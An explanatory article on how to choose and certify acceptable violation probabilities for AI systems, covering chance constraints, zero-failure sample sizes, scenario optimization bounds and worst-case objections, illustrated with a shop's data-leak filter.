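# How to Choose Acceptable Violation Probabilities for AI Systems

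## What a violation probability is and what a guarantee about one says

A chance constraint requires a system to obey a stated rule with at least a chosen probability. Engineers use one to keep failures rare when eliminating them is impossible or impractical. The idea comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) sets it out with an industrial example, and *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) lists its later uses in control theory, chemical processing, water management, power grids and machine learning.

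AI systems create the same need. Nobody can test a chatbot on every message it will receive, so a developer who wants to limit its failures has to express the limit as a probability or argue in some other way that the system is safe. If the limit is a probability, somebody has to choose the number. Arguments about the right number easily go wrong, partly because a guarantee contains two different probabilities and partly because neither means much unless we know what it is a probability of.

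### The constraint and its symbols

Suppose an AI agent answers customer-service messages for an online shop. It can look up accounts, but it must never disclose another customer's data. A filter with ten adjustable settings checks each reply before it goes out. One setting controls how closely a string of digits must resemble a card number before the filter blocks it.

The standard form of a chance constraint is

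P(g(x, δ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

- x is the design, meaning everything the designer gets to choose. In the example it is the ten filter settings.
- δ is one fresh case: a customer's message, the accounts in the database at that moment, and whatever randomness goes into the agent's reply.
- g(x, δ) is a score for how badly the design breaks the rule in that case, on a scale where zero or less means that it keeps the rule. Here g can simply count the details about other customers that get past the filter.
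- P is the probability over fresh cases from some stated distribution.
- ε is the tolerance, the largest violation probability that the designer or regulator accepts.

The violation probability of a design x, written V(x), is the probability that g(x, δ) is above zero on a new case. The chance constraint is then V(x) ≤ ε. Geng and Xie call both V(x) and ε the "violation probability", which can be confusing because V(x) is a property of the system and its surroundings that nobody observes directly, while ε is a limit that someone chooses.

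Under a chance constraint, every disclosure still counts as a violation of the shop's "never" rule. The tolerance sets how often the shop will accept violations. Control engineers call the stricter alternative a robust constraint, which requires g(x, δ) ≤ 0 for every possible δ. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes the chance constraint as a relaxation of the robust constraint, in which the designer accepts robustness against the large majority of situations and decides how large that majority must be.

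V(x) also depends on P. The same filter may leak far more often when the messages come from people trying to trick the agent than when they come from ordinary customers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Changing how the red team elicits harm, scores the replies or samples them changes the measured harm rate, even if the model stays the same. Campi and colleagues also allow P to express how important a designer considers different cases, rather than how often they occur. A 1% tolerance under such a P does not mean that at most one customer in a hundred will be affected.

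### One rule or several

Real agents have more than one rule to follow. Suppose the shop's agent must also refuse refunds above a limit and must not promise delivery dates the shop cannot meet. An individual chance constraint sets a separate tolerance for each rule. A joint chance constraint, which *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) treated early on, requires all the rules to hold in the same case with probability at least 1 − ε.

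Individual guarantees at 1% for each of the three rules do not provide a joint guarantee at 1%. If the agent breaks each rule in 1% of cases, the share of cases with at least one violation can range from 1%, if it breaks all three rules in the same cases, to 3%, if it never breaks more than one rule in the same case.

Geng and Xie give two ways to convert one kind into the other. A designer can split the joint tolerance among the rules so that the parts sum to no more than ε. This keeps the probability of breaking any rule within ε however much the violations overlap, but it can be stricter than necessary, and a good split is hard to find. Alternatively, the designer can replace the separate scores with their maximum, which is above zero exactly when some rule fails. This conversion is exact, but it can destroy mathematical structure that an optimizer would have used. That drawback doesn't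 affect someone who only wants to test a finished system, because they can simply count a case as a failure if the agent breaks any of the rules.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Since nobody can observe V(x), any claim about it rests on a sample. Control engineers call each sampled case a scenario. A guarantee from N scenarios has the form

P_sample(V(x) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β

with one probability nested inside another. The inner one, V(x), concerns future cases: how often will the agent disclose data once it is in service? The outer one concerns the luck of the draw. A sample can be unrepresentative, and Campi and colleagues mention the extreme possibility of drawing the same case N times. The confidence parameter β is the chance that the sampled data were so unrepresentative that the stated guarantee is false.

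Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, compare β and ε to the terms in "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework from machine learning. "Probably" corresponds to β and "approximately" to ε.

The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so engineers make β tiny. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) reports that values as low as 10⁻¹² are common and describes the result as "practical certainty". Lowering the tolerance takes many more samples, because the number required grows in proportion to 1/ε. Samari and colleagues point out that a guarantee of this type covers most cases but cannot exclude rare violations that might be critical. A shop with β = 10⁻¹² and ε = 1% can be practically certain that its guarantee holds, but the guarantee still allows one disclosure in every hundred cases.

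### The zero-failure test

The simplest such guarantee applies to a system that is fixed before testing begins. The shop freezes the agent and the filter, draws N cases from the distribution it cares about, and checks whether any reply discloses another customer's data.

Suppose that the system in fact misses its tolerance, so that V(x) is greater than ε. It then handles a single case cleanly with probability below 1 − ε. If the cases are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the system gets through all N cleanly with probability below (1 − ε)^N. So if the shop picks N large enough that

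(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

a system that misses its tolerance will pass with probability below β. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε), which for small ε is close to ln(1/β)/ε. With β = 10⁻⁶, a tolerance of 1% needs 1,375 clean trials and a tolerance of 0.1% needs 13,809.

| Tolerance ε | β = 5% | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 132 | 219 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 | 2,292 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 | 23,015 |

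Going across a row is cheap. Each step down costs about ten times as many trials.

The same inequality can be solved for the tolerance. After N clean trials, the smallest tolerance the record supports is 1 − β^(1/N). Doctors know an approximate version for β = 5% as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons that zero complications in n operations are compatible with a complication rate of up to about 3/n. By that rule, a hundred clean conversations are compatible with an agent that leaks in 3% of its conversations.

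β = 10⁻⁶ describes how rarely the test passes a bad system. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its tolerance, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was to be good before the test. Kaur instead calculates how much the test result should change a reader's prior view. By that formula, 520 clean prompts make a harm rate of 1% about 14 times less credible relative to a rate of 0.5%, but the reader's final view still depends on the prior one.

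The derivation assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the tester draws each one separately from the same distribution. The result holds only for that distribution, so it applies to the deployed system only if customers send the kind of messages that the tester sampled. Testers can easily lose independence without noticing. A thousand paraphrases of one message, or a thousand successive replies in one long conversation, are much closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

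The tester must also settle the rules before the test. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, requires the evaluator to fix the acceptable rate in advance and treats a claim as unresolved if the upper bound from the test exceeds that rate. A tester who wants to permit a few failures can use the exact limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which work for any count of passes and failures. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses them for pass/fail evaluations of AI agents. But the tester has to choose between the zero-failure formula and these limits before seeing the results. If the shop plans on zero failures, sees one, and only then decides that one is acceptable, the combined procedure passes bad systems more often than β.

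### Per what?

A violation probability is always a probability per exposure unit, which can be a reply, a task, an hour of operation, or a year. Suppose the agent discloses another customer's data in 0.1% of tasks, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a disclosure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disclosure is about 63%. A shop whose agent handles 1,000 tasks a day would average one disclosure a day.

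The risk can differ from case to case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that the corresponding query produces the failure. The paper addresses the difference in scale between testing and use. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, so a test can miss failures that may appear in use, even if both sets of queries come from the same distribution. By the same formula, to keep the chance of any disclosure below 1% over 1,000 independent tasks, the shop needs a tolerance of about 0.001% per task and enough clean trials to support it.

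Without independence, the 63% no longer follows. If the agent leaks only when the shop's account database has a particular fault, and that fault causes a leak in all 1,000 tasks, the violation probability per task can still be 0.1%. But the chance of at least one disclosure is then also 0.1%, and when it happens there are 1,000 disclosures at once. The average number of disclosures is one in both cases because, as Srivastava notes, averages add up whether or not the tasks are independent. The rest of the distribution does depend on how the tasks are related.

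Dependence can also make the probability of failure higher than independence implies. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones, such as acquiring resources. The evaluator starts the agent just before each milestone and records whether the agent gets past it. If a task has two milestones and the agent gets past each with probability r, it gets past both with probability r² when the attempts are independent. If a single hidden condition decides both attempts, the probability is r, which is far larger than r² when r is small.

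They also show that what a clean record supports depends on the unit of the claim. For example, suppose an agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the target is at most a 1% chance that it ever completes the task, at 97.5% confidence. This record meets the target for a campaign of 169 attempts or somewhat more if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

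Published results often leave the unit unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several AI developers and finds that their denominators count different things. One OpenAI result counts repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while tasks in a Gemini report get between 5 and 30 attempts depending on their difficulty. None of these counts can serve directly as N in the zero-failure formula. A "0%" reported without counts is worse, since it may be rounded.

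### When the test cases shaped the system

Now suppose the shop does not freeze the filter first. It collects 1,375 recorded cases, replays them, and adjusts the ten settings until no reply discloses anything. The record is as clean as before, but it no longer establishes that the filter meets a 1% tolerance with β = 10⁻⁶, because the settings were chosen to fit those same cases.

The conclusion fails because (1 − ε)^N is the chance that one particular bad system passes, but the shop has searched through many systems for one that passes. If each setting has only two positions, there are 1,024 possible filters. In the worst case, all of them miss the tolerance and each has a chance of up to one in a million of passing. The chance that at least one passes can then approach 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. That is about a thousand times the stated β, though still a respectable guarantee. With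 ten positions per setting, there are ten billion possible filters, and the same calculation gives a bound far above 1, which guarantees nothing. A flexible enough filter could pass by blocking exactly the account numbers that leaked in the recorded cases, without protecting the next customer.

The shop can fix this by freezing the tuned filter and testing it on fresh cases, where the simple formula applies again, or by using a theory that accounts for the tuning. The scenario approach, the branch of control engineering in which Campi and colleagues work, provides bounds for designs fitted to the data, but it requires more samples when the design has more adjustable settings. These bounds cover only the property that guided the fitting. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, needed a new theorem to certify properties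 not used in the design from the same data.

### Where the tolerance comes from

The mathematics does not determine what ε should be, and there are four main views on how to handle this. The first is that a designer or regulator should fix ε at the outset and then collect enough samples to show that the system meets it. The second is that ε should be loosened or tightened depending on how much performance is lost with each reduction in risk. The third, held by people who start from public safety, is that ε should be derived from the amount of harm society accepts, by converting a limit on injuries or losses into a probability per task. The fourth is to avoid stating a probability and rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that make specified safeguards mandatory, and on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough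 for a stated use.

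## Fix the tolerance first and collect enough samples to meet it

In the scenario approach, the designer chooses the tolerance ε and the confidence level 1 − β before collecting any data, calculates the number of samples N they require, collects that many, and then optimizes the design against all of them. The finished design meets the tolerance with confidence 1 − β. The designer doesn't need to know the distribution that the samples come from. The design also doesn't have to be frozen before the samples are collected, as it does for the zero-failure test.

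The approach grew out of *Uncertain convex programs*, in which Calafiore and Campi (2005) asked how many scenarios a designer must draw so that a solution fitted to them violates only a small portion of the unseen constraints.

### The scenario program

Optimizing directly under a chance constraint is hard. Just evaluating V(x) for one design means computing an integral over every possible case. The set of acceptable designs can also have an awkward shape, even when each single case imposes a simple constraint. A scenario program replaces the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints:

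minimize c(x) subject to g(x, δ₁) ≤ 0, g(x, δ₂) ≤ 0, …, g(x, δ_N) ≤ 0

For the shop, each δᵢ is one recorded case, and the cost c(x) measures how many harmless replies the filter settings x would block. The optimizer searches for the settings that block the fewest harmless replies but would have stopped every recorded disclosure. A solution always exists because blocking every reply would prevent all disclosures.

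The theory requires the problem to be convex in x. Roughly, if two filters both satisfy the rule in a given case, any blend of their settings must satisfy it too, and the blend's cost must be no higher than the same weighted average of their costs. The calculations below assume that the shop's filter has this property, which learned policies generally lack. The theory doesn't restrict how g depends on δ, so customers' messages can vary in any way. The number of samples also doesn't depend on the dimension of δ. Calafiore and Campi contrast this with the older method of laying a grid over the possible cases, where the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

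### Why ten settings have at most ten support constraints

Most of the scenarios do not affect the optimizer's final solution. A sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution is called a support constraint, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. For example, a marble on a tilted tabletop with walls around it comes to rest either in a corner where two walls meet or at the lowest point of one curved wall. Removing any other wall would leave the marble where it is, so at most two walls hold it in place on the two-dimensional tabletop.

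Calafiore and Campi prove this by contradiction. The version here uses Radon's theorem, a standard result in geometry, to shorten the proof, and it assumes a linear objective. Suppose a problem in d variables had d + 1 support constraints, and call its solution x*.

1. Removing the k-th support constraint lets the optimizer reach a cheaper design, x_k, which satisfies every constraint except the k-th.
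2. Draw a line from x* to each x_k, and cut all d + 1 lines with a flat surface on which the cost is slightly lower than at x*. Because the problem is convex, each crossing point still satisfies every constraint except possibly its own.
3. The surface has d − 1 dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any d + 1 points on it divide into two groups whose spans overlap. (With three points on a line, one lies between the other two.)
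4. A point in the overlap is a blend of the first group, so it satisfies the constraints that belong to the second. It is also a blend of the second group, so it satisfies those that belong to the first. It therefore satisfies all of them at a lower cost than x*, which contradicts the claim that x* was the solution.

This limit is why a tuned design works on new cases. Suppose the shop sets aside one of its N + 1 recorded cases, tunes the filter on the other N, and checks whether the filter leaks on the case it set aside. The filter can leak on that case only if the case would have been a support constraint in the problem with all N + 1. At most d cases can be support constraints, so at most d of the N + 1 ways of setting one aside produce a leak. The violation probability of a filter tuned on N cases is therefore at most d/(N + 1) on average. With ten settings and 3,260 cases, that average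 is at most about 0.3%.

### The exact condition

An average does not rule out unlucky samples, so the designer still needs a guarantee with a stated confidence level. Calafiore and Campi first obtained one from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean. Their condition was N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. For ten settings (d = 10), a tolerance of 1% (ε = 0.01) and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires 999,999,999 recorded cases. Campi and Calafiore's *Decision making in an uncertain environment* gives a rule with 1/β inside a logarithm, which reduces the number to 13,380.

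Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, then found a condition that nobody can improve on without further assumptions:

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. When d = 1, only the first term remains and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the zero-failure formula for a frozen system. A shop that tunes a single setting therefore needs no more cases than one that tests a finished filter. Each additional setting adds a term to the sum and increases the N required.

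With d = 10, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, the smallest N that satisfies the condition is 3,260, compared with 1,375 for the frozen filter. The extra 1,885 cases are needed because the same data is used to tune the filter and to certify it.

The proof starts with problems that have exactly d support constraints with probability one. Campi and Garatti call these fully supported.

Take d scenarios, solve the problem, and let α be the violation probability of the solution. It varies from sample to sample with some unknown distribution F. Now add scenarios until there are m. The first d remain the support constraints only if the solution violates none of the newcomers, which has probability (1 − α)^(m−d). But any set of d scenarios among the m could have played this part. There are C(m, d) such sets, all equally likely, and exactly one of them supports the solution. Their probabilities must add up to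 one:

C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d

Only one distribution satisfies all of these equations, namely F(α) = α^d. The distribution P of the cases has dropped out of the calculation, which is why the result holds whatever P is. To finish, take N scenarios and count only the outcomes in which α exceeds ε:

P_sample(V(x) > ε) = C(N, d) ∫_ε¹ (1 − α)^(N−d) d α^(d−1) dα

Repeated integration by parts turns the right-hand side into the sum in the condition.

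When a problem has fewer than d support constraints, Campi and Garatti inflate the solution into a ball until it touches d constraints, then run the same argument on the ball. If too many constraints touch the ball at once, they shift the constraints by small random amounts and let the shifts shrink to zero. With fewer than d support constraints, the violation probability can only be lower than in the fully supported case, so the condition is safe for every convex problem.

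For ten variables at ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition requires 2,942 samples, while the best previous bound, which Calafiore and Campi had reached by 2006, required 8,675. In another example, with three variables and 1,650 data points, the old bound gave a meaningless confidence of −47.4, while the exact condition gives about 1 − 10⁻⁵.

Finding N from the exact condition takes a computer. A simpler rule is sufficient, though it asks for more than necessary:

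N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to certify a learned controller for a racing drone. For the shop, this version gives 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 cases after rounding up, about 46% more than the exact condition.

### Confidence is cheap and a small tolerance is costly

When the shop tunes the filter on the data, N still grows roughly as 1/ε but only as ln(1/β), as in the zero-failure test. If the shop makes β a million times smaller, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², N rises from 3,260 to 5,008 under the exact condition. If it keeps β at 10⁻⁶ and makes ε only ten times smaller, from 1% to 0.1%, N rises from 3,260 to 32,699.

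This is a major reason to fix the tolerance first. Once β is settled, managers, customers and regulators have only one number to argue about, and they can do so before anyone has a stake in a particular result. Even researchers who prefer other methods admire the theory. In the survey *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (2012), Nemirovski, a leading figure in robust optimization, calls the result "really striking" because it needs only convexity.

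He also says the method's main weakness is its 1/ε growth, which makes it prohibitively slow at tolerances of 10⁻⁵ or less. He considers such tolerances uninteresting in finance but essential in engineering. To keep the chance of any disclosure below 1% over 1,000 independent tasks, the shop needs a tolerance of about 10⁻⁵ per task, and the exact condition then requires about 3.3 million cases. A designer with a good simulator can generate millions of scenarios, and the optimizer becomes the bottleneck, but a shop that relies on real conversations has to wait for customers to write them.

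In *FAST*, Carè, Garatti and Campi reduce the number of samples needed by splitting the work into two steps. The designer first optimizes on a small sample, for which they suggest about 20 scenarios per variable. The designer then draws a second sample and moves the solution in a straight line towards a design known to be safe in every case, stopping as soon as it satisfies all the new scenarios. The shop could tune its ten settings on 200 cases and then move all of them together towards "block everything" until the filter meets the requirement on another 1,382. This takes 1,582 cases instead of 3,260, or about 14,000 instead of 32,699 at a tolerance of 0.1%. However, the filter may block somewhat more than it has to, because the second step adjusts the settings only along one line.

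### Discarding scenarios for better performance

One odd conversation in 3,260 can force the whole filter to become much stricter. Sampling-and-discarding lets the designer drop some scenarios and pay for it in the guarantee. In Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, the designer draws N scenarios, removes k of them by any rule at all, and optimizes against the rest. The guarantee holds if

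C(k + d − 1, k) Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The sum now has k more terms, as if the design had k extra variables, and the factor in front accounts for the designer's freedom to choose which scenarios to remove. The theorem also requires the final design to violate every removed scenario, which rules out removing scenarios that had no effect.

If the shop wants to discard ten conversations and keep ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, it needs 6,555 cases, about twice as many as before. Part of that increase arises because the bound is looser than necessary. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) shows that the factor in front disappears if the designer removes scenarios in batches of d, each time including those that determine the current solution. The shop has ten settings, so one batch is ten conversations,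 and the number of cases needed falls to 4,868.

The designer can instead keep the sample fixed and raise the tolerance. Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve with a band around it to 2,000 data points, making the band as narrow as possible while it still contains every point they keep. A narrower band gives sharper predictions. A violation is a new point that falls outside the band.

| Points discarded | Width of the band | Upper bound on violation probability |
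|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

All the bounds in the example hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The first ten removals narrow the band by 29%, and the last forty in the table narrow it by about the same proportion.

The design's performance after discarding is less certain than its safety. Campi and Garatti prove that the objective value comes close to the true optimum of the chance-constrained problem if the designer removes the best possible set of k scenarios. Finding that set can take a lot of computation, and most users would remove scenarios greedily, one at a time. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) lists the absence of explicit performance bounds as a gap in the method.

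Discarding also shows what a tolerance means, because the shop would deploy a filter that it knows discloses a customer's data in ten real conversations.

### The worst-case objection

Many designers of safety-critical systems would refuse to do that. Their objection applies to any ε above zero, even if the designer discards nothing. A tolerance limits how often violations happen, but the designer doesn't know where they are, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad they can be.

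An example from Calafiore and Campi shows how badly a design can fail while meeting its tolerance, although they use it to illustrate the advantages of a chance constraint. The design is a single number x, which should be as small as possible. It must be at least a million in one case in a million, and at least zero in the rest. A design that covers every case sets x to a million. With any tolerance above one in a million, the best choice is x = 0, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in performance. But in the rare case that design falls short by a million, as if a town that needed a flood wall had none. A sample of 3,260 scenarios would contain no such case 99.7% of the time, so the designer would probably never learn that it exists.

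*Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the severity of violations, meaning how far a solution computed from sampled constraints can violate the full set of constraints, and relates this bound to the violation probability. The standard scenario guarantee doesn't include such a bound, so a designer who cares about severity has to add one.

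Robust optimization avoids the problem by looking for the best design that obeys the rule in every case within a set the designer describes, such as all combinations of wind speed and payload within certain limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a related approach for advanced AI. It calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Such a proof could still bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Unlike a bound from the scenario approach, this one would follow from reasoning about everything the model allows, so it would not depend on which cases were sampled.

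### Neural networks trained under hard and sampled constraints

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, tried both approaches on systems that move under random disturbances, such as a pendulum or an aircraft, and that must reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. To prove that a controller does this reliably, they train a neural network as a certificate. The network assigns a non-negative number to every state. The number must be at most 1 wherever the system can start and at least some large value L in the unsafe region, and it must fall on average as the system moves. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/L, which is 95% when L = 20.

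The hard method divides the state space into cells and computes, for each cell, a bound on how badly the network could violate the conditions anywhere inside it. Training reduces the sum of these bounds and splits troublesome cells into smaller ones. When the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold at every point in the space.

The sampled method draws random states and imposes the conditions only at those states. Kong and colleagues first train the whole network as usual, then fix all but the last layer and optimize that layer against the samples. This final step is a linear program, so the convex theory applies, and they choose N by the same simple rule as above. The conditions then hold, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, except on a set of states with probability at most ε under the sampling distribution.

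The table gives their results for one family of test systems, to which they could add dimensions without changing the form of the equations.

| Dimensions | Hard method: cells | Hard method: time | Sampled method, a million samples: time | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 0.013% |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
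| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 10 | not run | not run | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

The two methods ran on different computers, but that cannot explain a gap between 32 hours and half a minute, especially since the sampled method ran on a single thread of the older-style desktop processor. The hard method also trained controllers and certificates together, which the sampled method did not. It did this for four systems of two or three dimensions, all of which met a 95% target. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which took about 23 hours.

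The sampled certificates report results such as a probability of more than 99.99% of reaching the goal safely in ten dimensions. Kong and colleagues state that the bound follows only if the conditions also hold on the small set of states that the samples left uncovered. A system could pass through that set on its way to the goal, and the proof would then fail for that path. An ε of 0.013% therefore means that the certificate may be wrong on 0.013% of the states, weighted by the sampling distribution, not that the chance of an accident is 0.013%. The worst-case objection applies here because the safety claim depends on these rare states and nobody knows where they are.

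The experiment also shows why good average behaviour isn't enough. When Kong and colleagues skipped the final optimization and checked the ordinarily trained networks against the samples, every network violated a condition on at least one sample.

### Conservatism and scale

The more practical of the scenario school's two replies to the worst-case designers is that worst-case methods don't scale. The number of cells tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions per dimension make 100,000 cells in five dimensions and ten billion in ten. Samari and colleagues describe the same growth across methods that partition a system's states. Sampling has the same problem if the designer insists on covering every state. Kong and colleagues note that some sampling methods need exponentially many samples, while methods that accept a small uncovered set need a number that doesn't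 depend on the dimension. Five dimensions are enough to describe the state of a simple vehicle, but nobody has a comparable description for an agent that reads customer messages.

The other reply is that covering every case makes designs too cautious, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the flood-wall example, covering the last millionth of cases is prohibitively expensive. In another of Calafiore and Campi's examples, a small linear problem that they could solve exactly, the robust optimum was −1.5590 and the scenario solution, with ε and β both at 1%, was −1.5594. Full protection worsened the result by only 0.0004, so a designer who could have it would be foolish to accept a 1% tolerance. How much a design gains from tolerating violations depends on the problem, and the designer may not know the gain until they have both versions.

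Some problems allow a middle course that requires no samples. Nemirovski shows that, for linear constraints, a broad class of safe approximations to a chance constraint are equivalent to robust constraints, each of which must hold for every case in its own set. Suppose 100 independent disturbances, each between −1 and 1 and zero on average, add up to push a system towards its limit. A worst-case designer leaves a margin of 100. One of the approximations in Nemirovski's survey needs a margin of about 30 for a tolerance of 1%, and about 53 for one in a million. A much smaller tolerance needs only a moderately larger margin here because the designer knows something about the structure of the disturbances. The approximation depends on that knowledge, and Nemirovski calls the assumption of independence the actual bottleneck.

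Robust designers face a similar difficulty when they choose their set of cases. Romao and colleagues remark that the assumptions about the set's shape are often arbitrary. If the shop's set contained every reply the agent could write, including disclosures in code or in paraphrase, the only filter to pass might be one that blocks everything. Leaving some replies out means accepting that violations may occur there, without estimating how often. A proof of zero violations is most convincing for rules where the set is easy to state in full. For instance, the shop could use ordinary software to block any reply containing an exact match to a stored card number, and keep its 1% tolerance for disclosures that are harder to define.

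## Choose the tolerance by trading risk against performance

A team that fixes ε = 1% before it has any data does not know how much performance it will give up. Tightening the limit to 0.1% might block a handful of extra harmless replies, or half of all replies. On the second view, the designer should compute one or more designs and find out how risky each one is and how well it performs before committing to a tolerance. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi describe this approach in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, where the designer adopts or rejects a solution based on both its violation level and its performance.

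The designer knows the performance as soon as the optimizer finishes. The violation probability V(x) is harder to get because it depends on a distribution the designer doesn't know. The approach works because the number of scenarios that determine a solution is a good guide to V(x).

### Solve first, then count

The a priori bound loosens with each adjustable variable, since each could add a support constraint. Many designs have far fewer support constraints than variables, and *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) gives a tighter bound for them. The designer solves the scenario program, then removes the active constraints one at a time and counts how many change the solution. The bound depends on this count, called the complexity of the solution.

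Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points from a distribution in 100 dimensions and found the smallest sphere that contains them all. The design has 101 variables, which are the radius and the 100 coordinates of the centre. A violation is a new point that lands outside the sphere. With β = 10⁻⁶, the a priori condition limits the violation probability to 15.17%. When they solved the problem, only 28 points were support constraints, which lowered the bound to 6.71%. Because they had generated the points themselves, they could also calculate the true violation probability, which was 3.67%. They repeated the experiment 500 times. The number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43, the bound always held, and the true probability averaged 0.44 times the bound.

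Campi and Garatti show that the a priori formula is not valid here if 101 is replaced with 28. The formula for 28 variables applies to problems that can never have more than 28 support constraints, whereas here 28 is the number that one sample happened to produce. A simple solution to a complicated problem has a weaker guarantee than a solution to a simple problem, but the difference is small. The bound here is 6.71%, compared with the 5.97% that the formula gives for 28 variables.

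The valid bound for k support constraints is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

β/(N + 1) · Σ_{m=k}^{N} C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k)

The proof extends the argument for fully supported problems. For each k, let F_k(v) be the chance that, in a problem with only k scenarios, all k are support constraints and the solution has a violation probability of at most v. When there are N scenarios, a particular group of k determines the solution only if the solution they produce also satisfies the other N − k. If that solution has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−k). Adding this up over all the groups and all values of k gives the chance of a false claim. The probabilities must add up to one at every sample size. Only one distribution meets this condition in a fully supported problem, but here many combinations of F₀, F₁, …, F_d do, so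 Campi and Garatti bound the chance of a false claim over all of them. The ε(k) above keeps that chance at or below β even in the worst case.

For the shop, with 3,260 cases, ten settings and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives these bounds:

| Support constraints found | Complexity divided by N | Upper bound on violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| 6 | 0.18% | 0.96% |
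| 8 | 0.25% | 1.08% |
| 10 | 0.31% | 1.19% |

The shop could have claimed a 1% bound on the violation probability before it saw any data. Waiting to count the support constraints gives a tighter bound if there are six or fewer, and a slightly looser one if there are seven or more. No valid method can give a tighter bound at every count, because the a priori bound is already exact for fully supported problems.

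The shop also can't be sure beforehand that 3,260 cases will be enough. If the bound comes out too high, it can collect more cases and try again, but each attempt adds another chance of a false claim. With β = 10⁻⁶ per attempt, the total chance of a false claim over ten attempts is at most 10⁻⁵, which is still tiny.

### From a bound to an interval

An upper bound of 5% might describe a risky design or a safe one with too little data behind it. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, added a lower bound, which helps to tell these apart. For each complexity k below N, they solve

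C(N, k) t^(N−k) = β/(2N) · Σ_{i=k}^{N−1} C(i, k) t^(i−k) + β/(6N) · Σ_{i=N+1}^{4N} C(i, k) t^(i−k)

This equation has two solutions. The upper end of the interval is 1 minus the smaller solution, and the lower end is 1 minus the larger solution, or zero if that is negative. The interval contains V(x) with confidence 1 − β, whatever the distribution of the cases.

The violation probability lies around k/N because of the same set-one-aside argument that bounded its average by d/(N + 1). By that argument, the average violation probability of a filter tuned on N cases equals the average complexity with N + 1 cases, divided by N + 1. Replacing the complexity with its maximum, d, gives the earlier bound.

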